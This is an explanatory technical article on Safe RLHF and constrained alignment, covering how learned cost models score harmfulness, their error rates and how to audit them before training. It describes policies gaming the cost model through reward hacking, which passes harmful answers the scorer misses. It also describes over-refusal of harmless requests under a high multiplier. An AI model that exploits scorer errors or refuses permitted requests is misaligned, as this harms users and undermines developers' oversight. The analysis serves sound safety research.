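# How language models exploit learned harmfulness cost models in constrained alignment

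## How a learned cost model is used to keep a language model harmless

Constrained alignment methods train a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the harmfulness of its answers below a set limit. Training produces far more answers than people could read, so developers train a second model, called the cost model, on human judgements and use it to score harmfulness instead. Its score is an estimate of true harm, meaning the harmfulness that careful human judges would assign to an answer. The estimate is sometimes wrong, and training pushes the language model towards answers with good scores whether or not those scores are right.

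These methods extend reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of turning a text predictor into an assistant. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the three stages of RLHF. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example answers. They then collect human comparisons between answers to the same prompt and use them to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single number that is higher for preferred answers. In the last stage, the language model answers a stream of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The language model in this stage is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, which here are words.

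Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If $R(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen in a comparison, and a two-point lead raises that chance to about 88%. Only differences count, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. This doesn't matter when the aim is to pick the better of two answers, but it is a problem for setting a limit, because scores fitted only to comparisons don't define where acceptable answers end and unacceptable ones begin.

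### Why Safe RLHF uses two scores

In ordinary RLHF, annotators choose which answer is better overall. For many prompts, neither answer is clearly better. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks for help in becoming a serial killer. A refusal is safer, but a detailed answer follows the instruction more fully. Annotators who must pick one have to decide for themselves how much helpfulness to give up for safety. They will decide differently, and the reward model learns a blend of their judgments.

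Dai and colleagues, a group at Peking University, therefore asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. To test whether this made a difference, they also had the first round's answers judged the old way, with one overall preference. Annotators agreed 61.65% of the time on the overall question, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the annotators' work when the questions were separate, but less than 80% when there was a single question. A policy trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but gained much less in harmlessness than the policy trained with separate scores.

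The split helped, but two-thirds agreement on safety is not high. The cost model therefore learns from noisy judgements, and any modelling error adds to that noise.

### From annotation to scores

For each prompt, the current policy generates three to six different answers, which annotators judge in two stages. First, they read each answer together with its prompt and check it against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and misinformation about safety. They label the answer safe only if it poses no risk in any category, and unsafe otherwise. Then they compare two answers to the same prompt and make two independent rankings, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

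The labels and the rankings carry different information. Two answers with the same label, "safe" or "unsafe", can still differ in rank.

The annotators worked for a contractor, which tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched the researchers' answer key at least 90% of the time. The researchers rechecked at least a tenth of every batch. "Harmful" in this data therefore means harmful under one research group's guidelines, as applied by 70 trained people. That is a reasonable stand-in for true harm, but the labels may not carry over to a model deployed under different rules.

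Two scoring models learn from this data. Both start from LLaMA-7B, a pretrained language model from Meta of the same size as the policy, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, which set the zero point that the rankings lack. A score above 0 means harmful and a score below 0 means harmless, and more harmful answers should score higher.

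Dai and colleagues ran the whole cycle three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Each round used answers from the newest policy, and from the second round on the researchers added prompts from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful output. The conference version of *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that both answers were unsafe in 13,687 of roughly 31,000 pairs in the first round and in 1,973 of about 33,000 in the third. A safer policy gives the next cost model fewer harmful answers to learn from, and those that remain come from a policy already trained against an earlier cost model.

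### The constrained objective

With both scorers in place, the policy's training starts. Dai and colleagues first wrote down the goal in its strict form, a per-response constraint:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x,y) \le 0 \ \text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and every answer } y.$$

$\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over prompts and the policy's answers, and $C$ for the cost model's score. The goal is to make the answers as helpful as possible on average without any answer scoring as harmful.

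They did not train on this. Reinforcement learning works with averages over sampled answers and has no easy way to guarantee something about every answer a model might produce. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the same reason for the difficulty. So Dai and colleagues replaced the strict rule with an expected-cost constraint, a limit on the average. Written with all its parts, as Chittepu and colleagues set it out, the objective is

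$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,[C(x,y)] \le \tau.$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ should maximize mean reward while staying close to a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and keeping its mean cost at or below the limit $\tau$. In the Safe RLHF experiments, the limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two.

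Limiting the average cost is a much weaker constraint than limiting the cost of every answer. If nine answers score −4 and one scores +6, their mean is exactly −3. The batch meets the stricter of those two limits, even though one answer in ten is harmful by the cost model's score. Lowering the limit makes such cases rarer but does not forbid them.

The middle term of the objective is the KL penalty. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the training round. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the training code divides the probability that the policy gave it by the probability that the reference policy would have given it, and takes the logarithm. Summing these logarithms over each answer and averaging over the policy's own answers gives the KL distance between the two policies. The distance is zero when the policies behave identically and grows as the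 trained policy writes text that the reference policy would rarely write. The coefficient $\beta$, 0.1 in these experiments, sets the weight of the penalty.

Developers penalize drift from a reference policy to keep the language fluent and to limit overoptimization, which is training past the point where a better score still means a better result. The penalty does not measure harm. Alpaca-7B, the first reference policy, gave nearly equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers on the evaluation prompts, so staying close to it did not in itself prevent harmful answers. The second round used the policy trained in the first round as its reference, so the penalty limits drift within each round but not the total drift over three rounds.

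What remains is to make an algorithm respect the limit. Safe RLHF uses the Lagrangian method, a standard technique in optimization that turns a constraint into a price. The price is the multiplier, $\lambda$, and the policy trains on the combined score

$$R(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y).$$

If the multiplier $\lambda$ is 2, an answer with one more point of cost needs two more points of reward to score the same. The multiplier rises while the measured mean cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. A simpler alternative is to fix the weight in advance. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and with GPT-4 as the judge, none did as well as the adjusted multiplier on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Very high and very low weights improved one at the expense of the other.

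The training loop relies on learned models for its scores. The reward model supplies the reward, the cost model supplies the cost, and a running average of the cost model's scores adjusts the multiplier. People judge the answers again only after the round ends. If the cost model scores a group of harmful answers as harmless, those answers do not raise the multiplier, because the limit is checked only against the cost model's scores.

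### What counts as gaming

Gaming here means that optimization moves the policy towards outputs whose measured cost does not match their true harm. The term does not imply intent. The algorithm samples answers and raises the probability of those with a good combined score. It treats a low cost the same way whether the answer is harmless or the cost model is wrong. If a wrongly scored answer is also more helpful to the user, it earns a higher reward, and the algorithm raises its probability more.

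The cost model can make two kinds of error. Suppose a user asks how to cook dried kidney beans, and the policy gives a boiling time too short to destroy the toxin in raw beans. Careful judges would call that answer harmful, so if the cost model scores it at −2, the error is a false negative, or missed harm. Now suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen computer program, and the policy gives correct instructions. A score of +2 for that answer is a false positive, or false alarm.

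When the cost model misses harm, it pushes the policy towards harmful answers, which carry no penalty and may earn a high reward. When it flags harmless answers as harmful, it pushes the policy towards refusing harmless questions. The cost model can also classify replies correctly but get the size of their scores wrong. An empty reply and a useful, harmless reply should both score below zero, but if the empty one scores −10 and the useful one −2, the empty one counts eight points more towards meeting the constraint on average cost, which favours saying nothing.

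Scorers differ in whether they more often pass harmful responses as safe or flag harmless ones as harmful, and overall accuracy does not show which error is more common. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, Jev passed 30 as safe with high confidence. It flagged no harmless response as harmful with the same confidence. When they then used Jev's probability as the training reward, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed, as measured by a separate classifier, fell in all 11 runs. In most runs, however, it became a larger share of the remaining harm, because training removed the harm that Jev could detect more quickly.

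### Separate safety scorers in 2025 and 2026

The original Safe RLHF cost models are still in use. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a very small language model against the "unified" cost model that Dai and colleagues released. They had built that model to compare finished policies quickly and did not train on it themselves.

Large developers have kept the separate safety score but often dropped the constraint. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs. Each general query is assigned to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and only the matching model scores the response. They used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that longer training on such rewards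 may lead to reward hacking, or gaming the scorer. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, so that a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. OpenAI used this method to train GPT-5.

Other projects use an existing judge instead of a cost model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model, a classifier that marks prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, and uses it as the safety reward, both alone and together with a helpfulness score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that reads the task and the earlier turns of the conversation and scores responses to both harmful and harmless tasks. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), the policy model is also the judge.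 This avoids training a separate scorer, but the judge cannot detect kinds of harm that the policy doesn't recognise.

Outsiders can check little of this. The Qwen team publishes its guard's accuracy, which depends heavily on whose labels serve as the standard. The safety reward uses the 4-billion-parameter guard in strict mode. In that setup, the guard's F1 score (a combined measure of missed harm and false alarms, with 100 as perfect) is 92.7 on one English set of responses and 69.8 on the Safe RLHF set. Guo and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues give no error rates for their safety scorers where they explain how the scorers work. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra (2026) lists changes to "our grading during reinforcement learning" among its alignment improvements, but that phrase doesn't indicate how often the grader misses harm or raises a false alarm.

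## Testing the cost model before training against it

Unlike outsiders, the team that trains the policy can test the cost model, and the best time to do so is before training starts. The team can then correct the errors it finds with some extra annotation, before they can affect the policy.

### The loss that trains the cost model

In each pair of answers on which Dai and colleagues train the cost model, $y_w$ is the one that annotators ranked as more harmful, and $y_l$ is the less harmful one. The $w$ stands for "win", which is easy to misread, because here the worse answer wins. The safety label $s$ is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The loss, equation 6 in *Safe RLHF*, is

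$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(x,y_w)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The first expectation is the pairwise (Bradley–Terry) term, which is small when the more harmful answer scores well above the other. The second contains a label term for each of the two answers. Each label term is small when its answer is harmful and scores well above 0, or is harmless and scores well below 0.

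The labels set the zero point of the scores. If a harmful answer scores +2 and a harmless one −2, the pairwise term is 0.02 and each label term is 0.13, so the pair contributes about 0.27 to the loss. Adding three points to both scores leaves the pairwise term unchanged, but it moves the harmless answer to +1 and raises that answer's label term to 1.31.

Dai and colleagues tie the two kinds of term together with an imaginary answer, $y_0$, that lies exactly on the border between harmful and harmless and has a cost of 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a real answer $y$ is more harmful than $y_0$ is

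$$P(y \succ y_0) = \sigma\big(C(x,y) - 0\big) = \sigma\big(C(x,y)\big).$$

A "harmful" label counts as a win for $y$ over the border answer $y_0$, and a "harmless" label counts as a loss. The label terms are then also comparisons, all against $y_0$, which nobody has to write down.

If the cost model were trained only on the label terms of its loss, $\sigma(C)$ would be the predicted probability that annotators call an answer with score $C$ harmful. That probability is 50% at a score of 0 and about 5% at −3, the cost limit in the second and third rounds. The pairwise term also shifts the scores, so these probabilities are approximate, but a team can check them against human labels.

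Dai and colleagues also tested whether the loss needs both parts. When they used the raw output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, the policy's harmlessness improved much less. Without the label terms, the scores would have no zero point for adjusting the multiplier, and the method would have to use a fixed weight on cost.

### What the accuracy figures show

Dai and colleagues tested each round's cost model and the unified model on held-out data. They trained the unified model on an even mix of data from all three rounds.

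| Test accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety label (harmful or harmless) | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |
| Ranking (which answer is more harmful) | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |

Between the first and second rounds, the share of wrong safety labels rose from 4.4% to 15.5%. One possible cause is gaming, in which the first round of training moved the policy towards answers that are hard to classify. But in the second round the researchers also added red-teaming prompts, chosen because they had drawn harmful answers from the previous policy, and added a small penalty on large scores to the loss. Any of these changes could have lowered accuracy, and the figures do not separate their effects.

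The team could also give the first round's prompts to the new policy and score its answers with the first cost model. If the cost model is less accurate on these answers, they are harder to judge than the old policy's, since the prompts are the same. Scoring the old policy's answers to the new prompts would show how much of the fall in accuracy comes from the prompts. Both tests need new human labels.

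Accuracy also depends on how many of the tested answers are harmful. Human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, but only 2.45% of those from Beaver-v3, the policy after the third round. A cost model that labeled every answer harmless would be 47% accurate on Alpaca-7B's answers and almost 98% accurate on Beaver-v3's, so high accuracy on a fairly safe policy doesn't show that a cost model can detect harm.

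Annotators agreed with each other on safety only 66.53% of the time. This figure probably refers to comparisons between answers, since a model could hardly match 95.62% of the safety labels if people agreed on only two-thirds of them. If two annotators judge independently and agree that often, even a scorer that always sides with the majority can match a single annotator at most about 79% of the time. The cost model's ranking accuracy of 74% to 76% is close to that ceiling, so more training on the same kind of comparison is unlikely to raise it much. Small differences in cost between two answers are also weak evidence of which one is worse.

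### Can ranking push a safe answer above zero?

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the loss is faulty and uses a small example to show why the comparisons are damaging. Its method, CS-RLHF, replaces the cost model with a classifier trained only on safety labels.

The example has a very safe answer, $y_1$, with its score fixed at −0.9, and a second answer, $y_2$, which is also labelled safe but which annotators consistently rank as more harmful than $y_1$. The comparisons push the score of $y_2$ up and its safety labels pull it down. With $N$ comparisons and $K$ labels, the part of the loss that depends on $C_2$ is

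$$-N \log \sigma(C_2 - C_1) - K \log \sigma(-C_2),$$

and the best-fitting score is the one at which the two forces balance:

$$N\,\sigma(C_1 - C_2) = K\,\sigma(C_2).$$

A prompt with $K$ answers has $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so comparisons grow faster than labels. Five answers give ten comparisons and five labels. Pandit and colleagues calculate that at this two-to-one ratio $C_2$ settles at about +0.1. This positive cost classifies a safe answer as harmful because people found another answer even safer. Five answers per prompt is realistic for Safe RLHF, which compares every pair.

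However, the count does not match equation 6 as printed. The label terms are inside an average over pairs, so each pair contributes one ranking term and two label terms. Five answers therefore give 10 ranking terms and 20 label terms instead of 5. The example also assigns all 10 comparisons to $y_2$, although each answer appears in only 4 of the 10 pairs.

The following check is this reference's own calculation and appears in neither paper. It keeps $C_1$ at −0.9 and solves the balance equation for different counts.

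| How the terms are counted | Ranking terms on $y_2$ | Label terms on $y_2$ | Best-fitting $C_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the published example | 10 | 5 | +0.12 |
| Same example, with equation 6's 20 label terms | 10 | 20 | −1.02 |
| Equation 6, only the pairs that contain $y_2$ | 4 | 4 | −0.45 |
| Each answer's label counted only once | 4 | 1 | +0.7 |

The third row is the fair reading of equation 6. It shows that $y_2$ scores below 0 even in its worst case, where annotators rank it as more harmful than all four other answers and those answers all score −0.9.

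The result does not depend on the value −0.9. If $y_2$ scores exactly 0, each of its label terms pushes its score down with a gradient of magnitude ½. Each comparison with a less harmful answer pushes it up with a gradient of magnitude $\sigma(C_j)$, where $C_j$ is the other answer's score. This is less than ½ whenever $C_j < 0$. Equation 6 gives $y_2$ as many label terms as comparisons, so the downward push is stronger, and comparisons with more harmful answers add to it.

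So the claim does not hold under the printed weighting, as long as the less harmful answers score below 0. That condition can fail when annotators contradict themselves, for example by labelling an answer safe and then ranking it as more harmful than one they labelled unsafe. A real cost model also cannot set each score separately, because all its scores come from the same parameters. It may score safe answers above 0 for reasons unrelated to this argument.

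The last row of the table shows that a seemingly harmless cleanup in custom training code, counting each answer's label only once, brings the problem back because it leaves four comparisons against one label. Even then, the example assumes that the score of $y_1$ stays fixed. If the cost model can lower that score, it can satisfy the comparison without raising the score of $y_2$.

Pandit and colleagues give a second example, in which a safe answer scores −0.92, an unsafe one scores 2.61, and the loss is 12.2 even though both scores are on the correct side of zero. But they enter the safe answer as $y_w$, whereas Safe RLHF uses $y_w$ for the more harmful answer. Under Safe RLHF's convention, the same scores give a loss of about 0.44.

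### Does the cost model react to words or to harm?

The replacement cost model is also based on the claim that the original reacts to alarming words regardless of how the answer uses them. To test this, Pandit and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from their test data, generated answers with the Safe RLHF policy and with their own policy, and scored all the answers with both cost models. Human experts then reviewed the answers.

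| Policy that wrote the answers | Cost model | Passed as safe, of 1,000 | Safe according to humans | Harmful according to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Original | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Safe RLHF | Replacement | 786 | 714 | 72 |
| CS-RLHF | Original | 230 | 217 | 13 |
| CS-RLHF | Replacement | 898 | 842 | 56 |

On the Safe RLHF answers, when either cost model labeled an answer safe, humans agreed about 91% of the time. The models differed in how many safe answers they rejected. At least 714 of the 1,000 answers were safe, and the original model passed only 86 of those, so it wrongly rejected at least 628.

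The replacement also missed at least a quarter of the harmful answers. If at least 714 answers were safe, at most 286 were harmful, and the replacement passed 72 of those. The original passed eight. For someone about to train a policy, the share of harmful answers that get through matters more than precision, which is the share of passed answers that are safe. The replacement's precision was 91%, partly because most of the answers were safe to begin with.

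The replacement also had an advantage because Pandit and colleagues trained it on 2,500 examples from the same collection as the test prompts. They deliberately included harmless answers that contained sensitive words. They also used a different labelling rule, marking any answer with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's apparent intent.

XSTest is a public benchmark from outside that collection, with 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. Pandit and colleagues combined the results into one score, weighting the harmless prompts at 0.7 and the harmful ones at 0.3. On answers from the Safe RLHF policy, the original cost model scored 0.07, the replacement 0.91, and human judgements 0.89.

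The original cost model got 18 of the harmless prompts right but only 14 of the harmful ones. Because it flags nearly everything, it should have done well on the harmful prompts if "right" meant detecting harm. The low count makes sense only if "right" on those prompts means passing a proper refusal as safe. On that reading, both parts of the score count passed answers as correct, and a cost model that passed everything would get a perfect 1.0. The replacement's score, slightly above the human one, is consistent with this. XSTest would then be good evidence about false alarms but almost none about missed harm.

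### Why would a policy fail its own cost model?

The original cost model flagged 906 of the 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF policy. This is strange, because training had pushed that policy towards answers with a low cost.

A limit on the average allows many answers to score above 0, but 906 out of 1,000 is hard to reconcile with a mean of −3. Even if those 906 answers scored only +0.1 each, the other 94 would have to average about −33. Under the first round's limit of 0, they would need to average only about −1, so a first-round policy could in principle produce this many answers above 0. In Dai and colleagues' plots, however, the unified cost model scores most of the third-round policy's answers below 0.

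Harder prompts could account for some of the failures, since the test data from Pandit and colleagues contains many jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. But Pandit and colleagues found the same pattern on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data, where the original cost model caught all 534 harmful answers but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was 58%, while Dai and colleagues measured between 85% and 96% on the same kind of data. A different selection of test examples is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

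A more likely cause is the way the scores were read. The original cost model can output any number, and 0 separates safe answers from harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues report its scores on a scale from 0 to 1 but do not explain the conversion. For their own cost model, the cut-off is 0.5. If they converted the original's scores with the logistic function $\sigma$, a score of 0 becomes exactly 0.5 and the same cut-off works. With another conversion, 0.5 could correspond to almost any original score. A cut-off that is much too strict would produce this pattern of no missed harm and false alarms on nine out of ten safe answers.

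A wrong cut-off cannot fully explain the printed examples, because their scores are also in the wrong order. A plain refusal to suggest a place for a murder scores 0.985, the highest of all, while an answer about getting information past state surveillance, which humans labelled unsafe, scores 0.839. No cut-off can pass the first and flag the second. Either the original model does respond to the topic of the prompt, or its input was in a different format from the one used in training, which can make any learned scorer unreliable. A reversed sign would not explain the scores, because the model would then have missed most of the harmful answers in the test data.

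So the 94 passes against 786 should not count as a measurement of keyword sensitivity. Scale or cut-off probably explains much of the difference. The printed examples suggest that something else is wrong too, but they were hand-picked, so they cannot show how often. To find out, someone would have to run the original cost model in its original format with a cut-off of 0 and check whether it reproduces the published accuracy. The two models should then be compared at cut-offs that give them the same rate of missed harm.

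### An audit before training

That dispute suggests that an audit should start by scoring a few dozen obvious cases: plain refusals, ordinary helpful answers and clearly harmful ones. The scores should fall on the expected sides of the cut-off. If the cost model came from someone else, the team should also reproduce its published accuracy. A failure at this stage usually means a mistake in the setup, and further results would be meaningless until the team fixes it.

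The main results are the missed-harm rate, which is the share of harmful answers that the cost model passes, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Human judges should decide which answers are harmful without seeing the model's scores. Each answer should have at least two judges because one person's verdict is noisy.

Suppose 90% of the policy's answers score below 0, and judges find 2% of those harmful. The other 10% score above 0, and judges find 60% of those harmful. The cost model is then right about 94% of the time, and its false-alarm rate is only 4%. But 7.8% of all answers are harmful, and 1.8% are harmful yet score below 0, so the missed-harm rate is 23%.

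#### Contrast pairs

To find out whether the cost model responds to alarming words or to harm, the team needs examples in which the two vary independently. In most natural data they occur together, because harmful answers tend to contain alarming words. The test set should therefore contain both harmful and harmless answers, with many examples of each that use alarming words and many that don't.

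| | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming words | Correct steps for killing a frozen program | Practical help with a violent crime |
| Neutral words | A sound recipe for baked potatoes | A boiling time for dried kidney beans that leaves the toxin intact |

In a good cost model, the mean score differs greatly between the columns, which shows the effect of harm, and by close to 0 between the rows, which shows the effect of wording. XSTest's harmless prompts cover only the top-left cell, where the wording is alarming but the content is harmless. The bottom-right cell, where the content is harmful but the wording is not alarming, needs the most attention because a scorer that relies on alarming words will miss the harm there, and tests for false alarms will not reveal those misses.

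Some pairs should keep the prompt fixed and change only the answer, for example from safe advice to dangerous advice on the same subject. These pairs test whether the cost model's score depends on the answer or only on the prompt. The set should also include answers that refuse and then give harmful details, because refusal wording can cause a cost model to score them wrongly. Dai and colleagues found such answers when they attacked their own policies.

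#### Samples from the policy

Contrast pairs show what changes the cost model's score, but not how often those features appear in the policy's answers. To measure this, the team should sample answers from the policy it is about to train, using the training prompts and sampling settings. Safe RLHF sampled at a temperature of 1.2 during training, which gives much more varied text than the greedy decoding (always taking the most likely next token) used for its evaluation plots. An audit of greedy answers would miss much of what the cost model scores in training.

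Evidence for this step is mixed. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) studied how well a model's test accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained on it, using reward models rather than cost models. They trained ten reward models, flipping a different share of the training labels for each, then treated each in turn as the true standard and the others as imperfect substitutes. The rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's result was 0.61 with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Safe RLHF also uses, and 0.75 with best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of several answers. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies.

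Using test answers from the model to be trained did not consistently improve the prediction. The correlation rose slightly with PPO, to 0.65, and fell with best-of-n sampling, to 0.64. So there is little reason to think that these answers make a single accuracy figure a better forecast. They are still needed to estimate the error rates at the start of training, which cannot be estimated from another model's answers.

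Wen and colleagues found clearer support for two other choices. Replacing or rewording the test prompts weakened the prediction for PPO, so there is reason to audit on the prompts that training will use. Collecting more answers per prompt strengthened the prediction, even when the total annotation budget stayed the same.

Policy samples contain few harmful answers when the policy is fairly safe. To measure a missed-harm rate of around 10% to within five percentage points, the team needs about 140 harmful answers. Collecting that many would take about 260 random samples from Alpaca-7B, but more than 5,600 from a policy as safe as Beaver-v3.

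#### Score bands

Sorting the samples by cost before annotation helps with this and also shows how errors vary with the score, which overall rates hide. The team divides the scores into bands, such as below −6, −6 to −3, −3 to 0, and above 0, and has people label the same number of answers in each. Weighting each band by its share of the policy's output then gives the overall error rates.

The share of harmful answers should fall steadily from the highest band to the lowest. Near −3 it should be roughly 5% if the scores behave like the probabilities described earlier. If judges find 15% there, a limit of −3 is much looser than it appears. If the lowest band has a larger share of harmful answers than the one above it, the scores no longer rank answers correctly in that range, and a stricter limit could make the policy more harmful.

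The low bands need more annotation than their share of the current output suggests, because training will move the policy into them. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that with PPO, a reward model's accuracy best predicted the outcome when the test compared top-ranked answers with middling ones, near the region the policy was heading for. For a cost model, that region is the lowest scores. If the current policy produces too few answers there to label, the team can generate many answers per prompt and keep those with the lowest cost, to see early on what training is likely to favour.

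## What constrained training rewards when the cost model is wrong

The strength of the push towards the lowest cost scores depends on the multiplier λ, which Safe RLHF adjusts throughout training. A high λ favours answers with very low scores, such as refusals, while a low λ favours the most helpful answers among those the cost model scores as safe, including harmful answers scored wrongly. Most of this follows from the formulas alone, and training runs have confirmed only parts of it.

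### One training step

In each training step, the policy generates two answers to every prompt in a batch. The reward model and the cost model score only whole answers, so the algorithm must estimate how much each token contributed to the scores. Critic networks, trained alongside the policy, predict the final score from the text so far. The algorithm compares these predictions with the outcome to give each token an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the answer turned out than expected.

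The policy then trains on the combined score, divided by $1+\lambda$:

$$\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y)}{1+\lambda}.$$

The division keeps the updates from growing with the multiplier. It shrinks the weight on reward without changing which answer scores best. Reward and cost count equally at λ = 1, but at λ = 10, cost has 91% of the weight and reward has 9%.

After the policy update, the multiplier changes according to

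$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar{C} + d),$$

where $\bar{C}$ is a running average of the cost model's scores, $\alpha$ is a learning rate, and the cost limit is $-d$. Suppose that the limit is −3, the mean cost is −1, and λ is 1. The policy is two points over the limit, so with $\alpha$ = 0.04 the logarithm of λ rises by 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08, and λ rises to about 1.08.

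Dai and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate of λ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| PPO clip range | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight on supervised data | 8 | 2 | 1 |

The multiplier λ changes faster when it is larger, because λ also appears on the right-hand side of its update. If the policy stays two points over the limit, λ grows from 1 to 2 in about seven updates and is above 60 after fourteen. Starting from 0.1, it needs more than 110 updates to reach 1. The constraint therefore regains its force slowly after a long period under the limit, and it can outweigh the reward during a long violation. The published settings include no upper bound on λ. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* uses a bound of 10 in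 its experiments, and a reimplementation of Safe RLHF should have one too.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the basic multiplier update to integral control, in which a controller responds to the accumulated error. The controller can overshoot because the accumulated error remains after the current error has gone. A 2020 method by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, cited in the textbook, reduces this overshooting by also responding to the current error and its rate of change. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) recommends not updating λ during policy training, because measurements of a language model's performance are too noisy.

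### When the limit is broken

While the mean cost is above the limit, λ rises, which most favors the answers with the lowest measured cost, probably including refusals. For their guarantees, Wachi and colleagues and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* both assume that some policy keeps its cost below the limit by some margin, and both give a model that refuses as their example.

The same pressure applies to harmless requests. Suppose a useful, harmless answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of −2, while a refusal has a reward of −2 and a cost of −8. The refusal has the better combined score whenever λ is above 5/6, even though the cost model has correctly classified both answers as harmless. These scores are hypothetical, but Wachi and colleagues say that Safe RLHF often produces harmless but unhelpful answers in actual training.

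### When the limit is met

Once the mean cost falls below the limit, λ falls too and reward has more influence. Training then favours harmful answers that the cost model misses and that earn a high reward, because any value of λ penalises two answers with the same measured cost equally.

Two papers give direct evidence that the multiplier behaves this way. Dai and colleagues plotted λ against average cost during the first round and report that λ fell once the policy satisfied the constraint. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* shows λ rising while cost exceeds the limit and falling afterwards, in a run of only 20 steps.

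The effect on the answers is less clear. In the third round of Safe RLHF, the policy moved towards higher reward while most of its answers stayed below zero on the unified cost model. The formula predicts this pattern, and missed harm could have produced some of the gain in reward. But human annotators judged few of the resulting policy's answers harmful, so a lower λ did not lead to widespread missed harm on the evaluation prompts.

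A comparison of four cost limits in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* also fits the formula. Loosening the limit from 1.4 to 1.6 raised the mean reward from −12.3 to 1.7 and the mean cost from −2.5 to 5.6. The sizes of these changes are hard to trust. Reward rose 5.7 points between limits of 1.495 and 1.5, which looks more like variation between short runs than an effect of the limit. The policy trained with a limit of 1.495 also does much worse on both scores than a fixed-λ policy elsewhere in the paper, although the paper presents the adaptive version as an improvement. All these scores come from learned models, so the scores are weak evidence about true harm.

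In practice, the Lagrange multiplier λ may settle near a positive value at which the policy just meets the cost limit. Training then favors both high reward and low measured cost, so it reinforces high-reward responses whose harm the cost model misses.

### How errors reach other prompts

All prompts share one multiplier, λ, so a scoring error on some answers changes how heavily training penalizes cost on all the others. Suppose one answer in ten has a true cost of 4 but a measured cost of −1. The measured mean is then half a point too low, and with a limit of −3, λ stops rising when the true mean is still −2.5. False alarms raise the measured mean and therefore λ, which makes training favor refusals more, even on prompts where the cost model makes no mistakes.

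Ordinary RLHF has no cost limit to satisfy. A higher reward model score is always better, so the pressure to exploit that model's errors never eases, although a KL penalty can restrain it. In constrained training, the pressure to exploit the cost model's errors eases once its scores are low enough. The pressure to exploit the reward model's errors remains and grows as λ falls.

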